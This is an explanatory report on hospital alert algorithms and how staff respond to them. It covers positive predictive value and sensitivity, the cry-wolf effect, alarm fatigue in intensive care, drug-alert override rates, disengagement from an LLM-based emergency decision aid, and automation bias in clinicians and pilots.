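An algorithm's sensitivity is often lower among the cases that staff miss than among all cases, because patients with few visible signs are hard for both staff and software to identify. If their errors were unrelated, Model A would flag 17 of the 20 patients that staff missed (85%) and Model B would flag 19. The example assumes that some errors are shared, which reduces these numbers to 10 and 15. Real overlap can be larger. In the Copenhagen recordings from 2014, the model flagged 84% of all cardiac arrests but only 46% of those that dispatchers had missed.

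Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that people searching images miss a high proportion of targets that appear only rarely, so software can help more when critical cases are rare. But rarity also lowers the PPV, the share of alerts that are correct, and earlier research on cancer screening found that incorrect cues make people's searches worse.

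Now suppose that staff comply with half of Model A's alerts for patients they would otherwise have missed, and with a fifth of Model B's. These figures are assumptions, like the rest of the example.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed patients flagged | 10 | 15 |
| Assumed compliance | 50% | 20% |
| Added detections | 5 | 3 |
| Patients found in total | 85 | 83 |
| Alerts per added detection | 68 | 362 |

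Model B, the more sensitive model, leads staff to find two fewer patients than Model A. It flags one and a half times as many of the missed patients, so it adds more detections whenever compliance with its alerts is more than two thirds of compliance with Model A's. If compliance with Model A stays at 50%, Model B adds more detections once compliance with its alerts passes 33%. If compliance with Model B stays at 20%, it adds more only when compliance with Model A drops below 30%. At 50% compliance for both, Model B would add 7.5 detections and Model A would add 5.

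Compliance in the formula covers only the patients whom staff would have missed, and it is probably lower than compliance with alerts in general. Staff will readily act on an alert about a patient they were already worried about, but an alert about a patient who seems well contradicts their judgement and is much less likely to be right. If staff aren't worried about any of the patients whom the models flag falsely, Model A produces 267 alerts that could change their minds, of which 10 are true (a PPV of 3.7%), and Model B produces 1,005, of which 15 are true (1.5%). A hospital that measures compliance across all alerts will overestimate how often staff act on alerts about patients they would otherwise miss.

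The formula also assumes that the alert never causes staff to miss a patient they would have found unaided, but it might if staff treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. Model A fails to flag 15 critical patients, 5 of whom staff would have found unaided. If staff overlooked all 5 because no alert appeared, Model A's entire gain would disappear. Model B fails to flag only 5 critical patients, all of whom staff miss anyway, so false reassurance would not reduce its gain. Its higher sensitivity is therefore an advantage in a unit where staff depend heavily on the software.

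People who set alert thresholds seem to choose better ones when they can see the PPV. Botzer and colleagues asked industrial engineering students to set the threshold of a warning system in a simulated factory, where the warnings were their only information about which products were faulty. All the students knew how common faults were and what each error cost. Some also received the system's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and others received the probability of a fault after a warning (the PPV) and after no warning. Every group's settings differed from the best one, but the group that received the PPV and the probability of a fault after no warning came closest.

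### Do people respond less when more alerts are false?

After enough false alarms, people respond slowly to an alarm or not at all. This is the false-alarm effect, also called the cry-wolf effect after the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz made it a research subject in its own right in 1984, with experiments that began with a simple threat and gradually grew more complicated. Later researchers asked how the response depends on the share of alarms that are true.

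In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90% of participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate they expected them to be true. For example, when a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter of all the alarms. The other roughly 10% responded to all of them or none.

Psychologists call the majority's strategy probability matching, and it is a poor one if nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. With a PPV of 25%, someone who answers a random quarter of alarms makes the right decision 62.5% of the time, while someone who ignores all of them is right 75% of the time. If misses are much worse than false alarms, it is best to answer every alarm. Either way, answering some at random is never better than the best choice between answering all and ignoring all.

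If the hospital's staff followed probability matching, they would comply with 25% of Model A's alerts and 9% of Model B's. Model A would then add 2.5 detections and Model B 1.3, so the less sensitive model would again do better.

People also respond more slowly to alerts with a low PPV. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly people reacted to warnings with different PPVs. Most responses were immediate at PPVs of 39% or higher, but they were clearly slower at 25%, the lowest value tested.

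Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of positive predictive values (PPVs) in four experiments with 256 students, who ran a simulated chemical plant. The students did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the product. They had five seconds to respond to each result. The system had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60% throughout. The researchers varied how common faulty containers were, which produced PPVs of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% for different groups.

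In the first experiment, the students could not check whether an alarm was correct. By the second half, those with a PPV of 10% responded to about 16% of alarms, while those with a PPV of 70% or 90% responded to almost all. Among the 35 students whose PPV was 50% or lower, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 answered some, and 3 answered practically all. Students lost as many points for a miss as for a false alarm, so ignoring the alarms was the best strategy for anyone with a PPV below 50%. Ignoring them also left more time for the arithmetic, and students in the groups with lower PPVs completed more orders.

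### When people can check an alert

Unlike those students, most triage staff can check whether an alert is right. A nurse can look at the patient, and a dispatcher can ask another question. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let students check the container before deciding. The check always gave the correct answer but took about eight seconds, during which the students could not do the arithmetic.

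The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false (a PPV of 10%), students checked most of them, and no student ignored nearly all of them. Students made the right decision on 98% of alarms at that PPV, compared with 87% when the PPV was 90%. With more reliable alarms, they often responded without checking, so they also acted on false ones. Checking slowed them down, and students in the groups with PPVs of 50% or lower completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

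In the third experiment, the check was made harder and took about 14 seconds, but students checked only slightly less often. In the fourth, the check was short again, but students had a third task, exchanging coolant between tanks. Students whose alarms had a PPV of 10% now ignored most of them, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90% of them. When the PPV was 30%, checking was still the most common response.

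These results suggest that either hospital model could lead to more detections, depending on how staff respond to its alerts. If staff checked every alert and every check was accurate, Model A would add 10 detections and Model B would add 15. If staff were too busy to check every alert, and ignored most alerts with a PPV near 10% but still checked most of those with a PPV near 30%, Model A could easily add more detections than Model B. The range in which compliance fell sharply in the fourth experiment lies between the two models' PPVs.

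A bedside check can also miss a case. Whatever caused staff to overlook those 20 patients may cause the person who checks again to overlook them too. Even a nurse who investigates all 1,085 of Model B's alerts may add fewer than 15 detections.

Manzey and colleagues changed the PPV by making faults more or less common, whereas a hospital that lowers a threshold changes the algorithm's errors. Wickens and Colcombe varied the threshold itself in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007). Student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while an alert helped them watch for other aircraft. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with it less and did better at the tracking task. They seem to have saved attention by ignoring some alerts, much as the chemical-plant students did.

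### False alarms, misses and attention

False alerts may also affect what people do when there is no alert. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, proposed the distinction between compliance and reliance after an experiment in which students inspected products with the help of a warning light. The students partly adjusted their responses to how informative the warning was, but they kept responding to uninformative warnings throughout. In principle, compliance should depend on the PPV, and reliance on how often the absence of an alert is correct. False alarms should then reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance.

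Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student followed a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and had to report when it left its safe range. This happened in 40 of 80 trials, and an automated aid announced these failures aloud to three of the four groups. One group's aid made no errors, another's announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and the third's gave no false alarms but announced only 8 failures. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

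| Aid | Failures announced | Failures students reported | False reports by students | d′ | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 96% | 7% | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 100% | 93% | 30% | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 20% | 96% | 18% | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |

(The percentages for students' reports follow from the rates at which they agreed with the aid.)

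In the clearest experimental case of a more sensitive alert giving worse results, students whose aid announced every failure but also gave false alarms did worse than students with no aid. They were less able to tell failures from normal readings and took more than twice as long to respond. Students whose aid missed four failures in five were more accurate and faster than those who had many false alarms.

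The result does not quite match the fable, because the students who received many false alarms still reported 93% of failures. That was only three percentage points below the group whose aid missed most failures, and with seven or eight students in each group, the gap could be due to chance. The students with many false alarms lost accuracy mostly by believing them, reporting a failure after 35% of the false alarms. The delay suggests they were checking the gauge and sometimes misreading it. In triage, the equivalent would be a nurse who investigates each alert and then calls a doctor for some patients who don't need one.

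False alarms also reduced reliance. Before any alarm had sounded in a trial, students who expected false alarms followed the target less accurately than those with the perfect aid, presumably because they were already looking at the gauge. Misses had no measurable effect on compliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people may regard the whole system as unreliable. The aid prone to false alarms also interrupted students 72 times, compared with 8 for the aid prone to misses, which may itself have been disruptive.

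Eye-tracking evidence is consistent with this. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where pilots looked while controlling a simulated drone. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention towards the instruments that the alarm was supposed to monitor for them.

Results from other experiments differ on how separate the two responses are. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alarms reduced reliance, but they cite an experiment by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, as evidence that false alarms affect both. The tasks may explain part of the difference. The drone pilots and gauge readers could check the instruments at any time, and had reason to watch them if they expected to have to judge an alarm quickly.

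Lower reliance on the software helps a hospital avoid omission errors, because nurses who distrust it will keep checking patients without alerts. But this checking takes up the time that the software was supposed to save.

### Air traffic controllers and conflict alerts

Students in laboratory experiments learn within an hour that an alarm is unreliable, and they can ignore it without hurting anyone. Air traffic controllers have years of practice with conflict alerts, which warn when two aircraft may come too close. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in American centres handling high-altitude traffic were nuisance alerts, which need no response, as were 44% in centres handling traffic near airports. The estimates are based partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they can't show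 whether controllers ignored alerts they should have heeded.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alerts make people respond to true ones less often or more slowly. They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities, and recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course in response, how long that took and whether the aircraft came too close to each other. In total, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts did not respond to true ones less often or more slowly, and aircraft there did not come too close more often.

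Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared, so many true alerts added nothing, as with the cardiac arrests that Copenhagen's dispatchers had already recognised. Controllers watch the same aircraft on their own screens, so they can judge a conflict without the software and check an alert at a glance. Checking was similarly easy in the second chemical-plant experiment, and this almost removed the cry-wolf effect.

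The comparison included only five facilities, a small sample for detecting a relationship with the rate of false alerts, and differences in traffic, staffing or training may have hidden one. The alerts also had a PPV of about 53%, far higher than that of most triage alerts. In the chemical-plant experiments, busy participants checked or followed most alarms when the PPV was 50%, and ignored most only when it was 10%.

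Some air traffic systems have a much higher rate of false alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months, and expert reviewers judged 313 of them false. A controller there would see a true alert about once every five or six months. Wickens and colleagues' reassuring result may not hold when true alerts are that rare, or for a busy ward nurse whose alerts are right one time in eleven.

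## Do people respond less to alerts when they receive more of them?

Clinicians who receive more alerts tend to act on a smaller share of them, and nurses take longer to reach a patient whose monitor has already sounded many times unnecessarily. Neither pattern proves that the number of alerts is the cause, because a system that sends more alerts usually also sends more false ones, which staff are right to dismiss. Staff may also respond less because they have learned to distrust the alerts or lack the time to act on them. Clinical studies support these two explanations more than the popular idea that people stop noticing a familiar signal, though few studies can separate the three.

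### Three explanations for a falling response

Habituation, which Ancker and colleagues call desensitisation, means that people respond less to a signal as it becomes familiar, as someone who lives beside a railway comes to notice the trains less. It would weaken responses to true and false alerts alike, so people would come to respond less even to an alert that was always right.

Overload occurs when people have more alerts and other tasks than they can handle. A nurse who would check three alerts in an hour may be unable to check twelve. The response rate should therefore fall at busy times and recover at quiet ones.

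In learned discounting, people learn from experience that a source is usually wrong and give it less weight. This depends on the share of its alerts that are false, not on how many there are. A nurse who gets one alert a week, always a false one, isn't overloaded but still has good reason to ignore the next. Ancker and colleagues, however, treat false alerts as part of overload, because sorting them from useful ones takes effort.

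| | Response should fall when | Response should recover when | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | the same alert keeps appearing, even if it is always right | the alert looks or sounds new | retire or redesign old alerts |
| Overload | many alerts or other tasks coincide | the workload eases | fewer alerts, more staff or better timing |
| Learned discounting | most earlier alerts from the source were false | staff see that the alerts have become more accurate | a higher PPV |

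Changing the colour of an alert with a PPV of 5% might draw attention to it for a few weeks, until staff learn again that it is usually wrong. Removing false alerts should reduce both overload and discounting, so if staff then respond better, it will be unclear which of the two was responsible.

The laboratory experiments on false alarms mainly show that students discounted unreliable alarms, and did so more when overloaded. They ignored these alarms when they could not check them or were too busy to. The sessions were too short to show whether people tire of an alert over months, which can only be studied in workplaces.

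### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

Drug-safety alerts warn a prescriber that a new drug may interact with another one or that the patient is allergic to it. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts, a range that Ancker and colleagues still cited in 2017. In Ancker and colleagues' own data, from 2010 to 2013, clinicians overrode more than 99% of warnings about interactions and allergies. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review of medication alerts, still treats high override rates as the behavioural side of alert fatigue.

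An override rate combines two very different numbers:

override rate = PPV × share of true alerts overridden + (1 − PPV) × share of false alerts overridden

The second part dominates when most alerts are false. In this invented example, a ward starts with 100 alerts a month. The middle column shows what happens if the hospital lowers the threshold and staff behave as before, and the last column what happens if the threshold stays the same but staff begin to neglect true alerts.

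| | At the start | Lower threshold, same behaviour | Same threshold, fatigued staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| False alerts | 70 | 260 | 70 |
| True alerts acted on | 27 (90%) | 36 (90%) | 18 (60%) |
| False alerts acted on | 7 (10%) | 26 (10%) | 7 (10%) |
| Override rate | 66% | 79% | 75% |

The override rate rises more on the ward where nobody's behaviour has changed, so a manager who looked only at that rate would worry about the wrong ward.

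The same arithmetic can make a remedy look more effective than it was. Ancker and colleagues cite work by Simpao and colleagues in a children's hospital, where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. Pharmacists may have paid more attention to the remaining alerts, but the rate could also have fallen this far without any change in how they responded. If they had accepted 7 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would accept 7 of the remaining 50, which is an override rate of 86%. Retiring those alerts would still have saved them time.

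To demonstrate fatigue, researchers need to show that people respond less to true alerts even when the evidence is as strong as before and staff are no more likely to know about the problem already. A lower alert threshold adds true alerts about patients with milder signs, which staff may reasonably be slower to act on. A comparison over time should therefore match alerts by the algorithm's risk estimate and check which were true. It should also follow the same people, since new staff may respond differently from those they replaced.

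Many overrides are appropriate because the clinician knows something that isn't in the record. Expert review therefore comes closer than a count of overrides to measuring how often clinicians dismiss warnings they should have heeded. Miller and colleagues (2011), cited by Ancker and colleagues, had experts judge which overrides of interaction warnings about warfarin, a blood thinner, were inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. The study was small, but its result is what we would expect if clinicians were overloaded by alerts.

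### Reminders in New York clinics

Ancker and colleagues looked for signs of alert fatigue in the records of 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of primary care clinics in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 326,000 drug alerts and nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them, by clicking "accept" or opening the suggested set of orders.

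In a study by Ancker and colleagues, clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Those above the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8%, compared with 26.7% for those below it. After adjusting for other differences, the study estimated that each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (95% interval 18% to 40%). About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was also associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate.

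These comparisons are between clinicians, so they do not show that any one clinician responded less as alerts accumulated. Dismissing alerts may also be part of the reason some clinicians receive more of them. If a reminder to order a test stops once someone orders it, a clinician who dismisses reminders will keep receiving them, and so will have more repeats and more reminders per visit.

Most repeated dismissals also seem to repeat a decision the clinician had already made. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of the repeats. When they had accepted it the first time, they overrode 52%. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. A doctor who has judged a drug combination safe for a patient will probably judge it safe again when renewing the prescription, and learns nothing new from the alert. Ancker and colleagues recommend removing such repeats,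 which would spare clinicians the interruption whatever the reason for the overrides.

Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, almost twice as many for each additional drug alert, which contradicts a simple account of overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they take. That is plausible, but if such a difference can almost double acceptance, another could explain some of the 30% fall.

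The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference to acceptance. This is weak evidence against overload, since a part-time doctor may see few patients in a year and still be rushed every working day. Studies of drug alerts have not consistently linked the number of alerts to overrides either. Van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship across the studies they reviewed, and Bryant and colleagues (2014) found none in their own data.

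For some alerts, what recipients already know may matter more than how many alerts they receive. Nurse practitioners were about four and a half times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, although both groups accepted fewer than one in a hundred. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners have had less training in pharmacology, so they may learn more from the warnings.

### Does a familiar alert stop working?

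If people habituate to alerts, they should respond well to a new one and then steadily less. Ancker and colleagues tested this with six reminders that the clinics launched during the study, using monthly acceptance rates from 46 clinicians. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, and patients who came late in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the other three showed no clear pattern.

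Six reminders are not many, and they may not have seemed new, because the clinicians were already receiving thousands a year from the same software. If they had grown used to its reminders, they could have responded poorly to the new ones from the first day, leaving no initial peak to decline from. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that this exposure may have hidden an effect.

The best-known evidence for habituation comes from alerts that asked doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial. Embi and Leonard (2012) found that the response rate fell steadily from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, but habituation is only one possible reason. Doctors may have discounted the alerts after learning that few of the patients were suitable, or they may have already approached the most promising ones. To isolate habituation, the researchers would have had to keep the quality of the alerts constant.

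### Monitor alarms in intensive care

Bedside monitors trigger an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate leaves its set range or when the software detects an abnormal rhythm. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports every alarm recorded in five adult intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The units treated 461 patients that month, about 66 at a time, and their monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. (This appears to be the hospital that PSNet's primer describes as having 66 beds and more than 2 million alerts a month.) Most of the alarms were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

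Four nurse scientists reviewed all 12,671 alarms for six serious rhythm disturbances, comparing the traces from seven heart-monitoring leads with signals such as blood pressure. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. The false share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat. One patient with weak electrical signals in most leads produced 45% of the alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also false.

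Many true alarms needed no response. Excluding one patient whose implanted device corrected the rhythm each time, the reviewers confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Only 12 of these episodes reached the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend drug treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Roughly one in 300 of the other patients' ventricular tachycardia alarms, true or false, signalled such an episode.

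Some of the alarms came from settings that nobody had adjusted. One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat of about 130 to 135 beats per minute, just above the hospital's limit of 130. The monitor sent alarms for both the rhythm and the rate, averaging 211 an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit and silenced the rhythm alarm.

Drew and colleagues' figure covers only six rhythm alarms, so it does not describe intensive-care alarms as a whole. Other counts give a much lower share of false alarms. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which patients had 950 to 987 alarm events a day, of which 15.3% were false and 70.8% valid. Valid alarms, such as the repeated heart-rate alarms in San Francisco, report the patient's condition correctly but may still be useless. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*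 cites earlier studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms were actionable, meaning that they called for a response.

These counts don't measure how staff responded. Drew and colleagues describe a case, widely reported in 2010, in which a patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before a fatal cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Habituation could explain why staff didn't remember the alarms, but they could also have been too busy to take them in, or have heard them, assumed they were false and then forgotten them.

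### How quickly nurses respond

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) used video to measure nurses' responses to alarms directly. Between August 2012 and July 2013, they filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, using up to six cameras in patients' rooms. Reviewers classified an alarm as actionable if it correctly reported the patient's condition and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. By that definition, 87% of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward were non-actionable.

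In one study, researchers timed how long nurses took to enter a patient's room, or look in through a door or window, after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. For each of 647 such alarms, they counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient's monitor in the previous two hours. Nurses took longer to respond after 30 to 79 non-actionable alarms than after fewer than 30, and longer still after 80 or more, both in intensive care (P < .001) and on the ward (P = .009).

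The statistical test compared responses to different alarms by the same nurse, so the result isn't merely due to slower nurses having patients with more alarms. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. A nurse whose patient had many alarms may also have had more work to do, or may have known that the child kept pulling at a sensor. Most alarms also sent a text to the nurse's phone, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so nurses outside the room had little information except what that patient's earlier alarms had turned out to mean.

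Responding slowly to the hundredth alarm from a restless child is usually harmless. To show harm, or fatigue in the strict sense, Bonafide and colleagues would have needed to compare responses to actionable alarms alone, and the ward had only about 14 of those, too few for a comparison. They said only that alarm fatigue could explain their results.

They also suspected that nurses would respond faster once a patient's alarm had proved serious, but had too few cases to check. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), a larger study at the same hospital, provided some evidence for this. Nurses responded faster if they had already answered an alarm that needed intervention, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*. They were also faster early in the shift, when they had only one patient, when they had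 less than a year's experience and when the alarm was for a lethal rhythm.

Learned discounting predicts the effect of an earlier serious alarm, because such an alarm gives the nurse a reason to believe the next one. But a child who has just needed treatment is also more likely to need it again, so the nurse may be responding more to the child's condition than to the monitor's record. Slower responses late in the shift and when a nurse has more than one patient suggest tiredness or overload. Inexperienced nurses' faster responses fit either habituation or discounting, since both take time to develop.

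Despite their fatigue, these nurses responded much faster to critical alarms than to alarms in general. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that they took about a minute on average to respond to the 50 alarms, out of 11,745, that the researchers deemed critical. The typical response to all alarms took more than ten minutes. If the nurses had simply stopped noticing alarms, they should have been about as slow to respond to the urgent ones, so they evidently could tell which were urgent, perhaps from the type of alarm or from knowing which children were unstable.

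### What the newer studies measure

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly recorded what staff say about alarms or summarised earlier work, rather than timing responses to true alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Some staff ignored the alerts or deliberately switched them off. This tally shows that complaints are common, but it doesn't measure how much the response falls for a given number of false alerts.

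In Germany, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a university hospital in early 2024. Nurses who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly different fatigue from those who worked fewer (P = .32). This is weak evidence against the idea that fatigue simply accumulates with exposure, because 70 nurses are too few to exclude a moderate difference and some of the most fatigued may already have reduced their hours.

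Questionnaires can also miss people who have stopped paying attention to alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician said that the record system had no effective alerts, "so we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". Someone who has learned to ignore every alert may therefore report no fatigue, while a nurse who feels worn out may still be checking every patient.

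*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue and lack evidence on how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. The common assumption that more alarms cause more fatigue is reasonable, but nobody has established a safe number per shift.

### SHAKED: doctors who stopped opening the tool

Use of SHAKED, an accurate decision aid for emergency doctors, fell steeply in a 2026 evaluation in *Nature Medicine*, though the tool did not send alerts. SHAKED combines several large language models. ynet's *בני אדם טועים יותר* ("Humans Err More"), an article published jointly with Israel's Rambam hospital, describes it as gathering information from different sources and presenting what is relevant to the doctor. SHAKED's developer, Shahar Shelly, heads the hospital's neurology department.

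*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the AI tool. Use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (95% interval 17% to 38%). If that effect is constant, a doctor who opens it for half of patients at the start of a shift would do so for about 21% after four hours and 7% after eight.

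Yesil attributes the decline to exhaustion. Exhaustion may explain the fall within a shift, but later hours can also bring more patients or a different mix of cases. Exhaustion during shifts doesn't by itself explain why use fell from week to week, because doctors have a break between shifts. Doctors may have tried the tool out of curiosity and then used it only for cases where it helped. Their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

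Frequent errors are an unlikely reason, since expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. But the doctor may already have thought of what the software suggests, and opening it to read the suggestion takes time.

Doctors had to open SHAKED themselves, so the fall in use measures disengagement rather than a weaker response to alerts. A doctor who never opens the tool hasn't seen its advice. An alert would show that doctor the advice, but it would also interrupt them during the hours when they have the least time to deal with an interruption.

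Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with SHAKED, but that difference could be due to chance (P = .077). Because doctors were using the tool for a shrinking minority of patients by the end, even a real benefit to those patients would have been hard to detect in the averages.

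## When do people follow a wrong alert or trust a wrong silence?

People are most prone to follow wrong software output when the software is usually right, and they overlook more problems when they expect software to point them out. Experiments have found such errors among students, pilots, radiologists and pathologists. It is harder to tell how many of these errors are due to automation bias, because a person who sensibly follows an aid that is right nine times in ten will still sometimes be wrong.

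### How researchers measure automation bias

A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt proposed counting "negative consultations", in which someone makes the right decision, then changes it to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), the medical studies in that review reported rates of 6% to 11%. *Stuck on Suggestions* also cites a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely (presumably a relative increase, such as from 20% to 25%).

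The measured rate at which people follow wrong advice depends heavily on which decisions are counted. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer and cited sources from CORA, an assistant built on a language model, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of those the physician switched to a wrong answer. Those 17 are 2.3% of all decisions, but 35% of the decisions in which wrong advice could have caused this error.

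The share of all decisions measures the total harm, while the share of decisions at risk measures how well people resist the software's errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial of software for lung pathology in which readers adopted a wrong output in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The software was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so readers adopted about one in ten of its errors.

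People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to wrong advice. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study abandoned 23 correct answers, including six in cases where CORA's answer was also correct. Measuring how many reversals would happen anyway requires a control group that reconsiders its answers without advice.

To measure omission errors, researchers have to give the same cases to people with and without the aid and compare how many each group misses. They can't count these errors as reversals, because there is no advice to follow when no alert appears. A nurse who misses a deteriorating patient when no alert appears might have missed the same patient without the software.

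Even when wrong advice makes decisions worse, that doesn't prove bias, because the software may have deserved the weight people gave it. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of decisions, so a physician who always adopted its answer would have done better than the physicians did. They rejected its advice in 61 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong and CORA was right, so as a group they made more errors by resisting its right advice than by giving way to its wrong advice. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as reliance and trust often don't show when software is useful to clinicians.

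### Students and pilots in flight simulators

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the founding experiment, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and four gauges for events that required them to press a button. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

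Over about 67 minutes there were 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them and a wrong prompt for another six. The table shows how many events the average student handled correctly in each group. (The figures for wrong prompts follow from the other averages and the reported errors.)

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
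| 6 events with a wrong prompt | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events for which it gave no prompt, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The joystick task can't explain this by itself, because both groups did it. The students with the aid seem to have relied on the software to notice events for them. They also followed 65% of the wrong prompts, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown the error. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong prompts, and only one student followed none.

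According to the abstract of the 1999 article, unaided participants outperformed those with the aid. The figures in Skitka's report show this only for events where the aid failed. Over the whole session, students gained about 11 correct responses from the aid and lost about six. That is a net benefit if all events matter equally, but the aid would do much more harm than good if the events it failed to flag were emergencies such as engine fires.

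On average, the students underestimated how often the aid gave correct directions, putting it at 82% when the true figure was 94%. Their errors came from failing to check an aid they knew could be wrong, so telling people a system's error rate may not be enough to make them check it.

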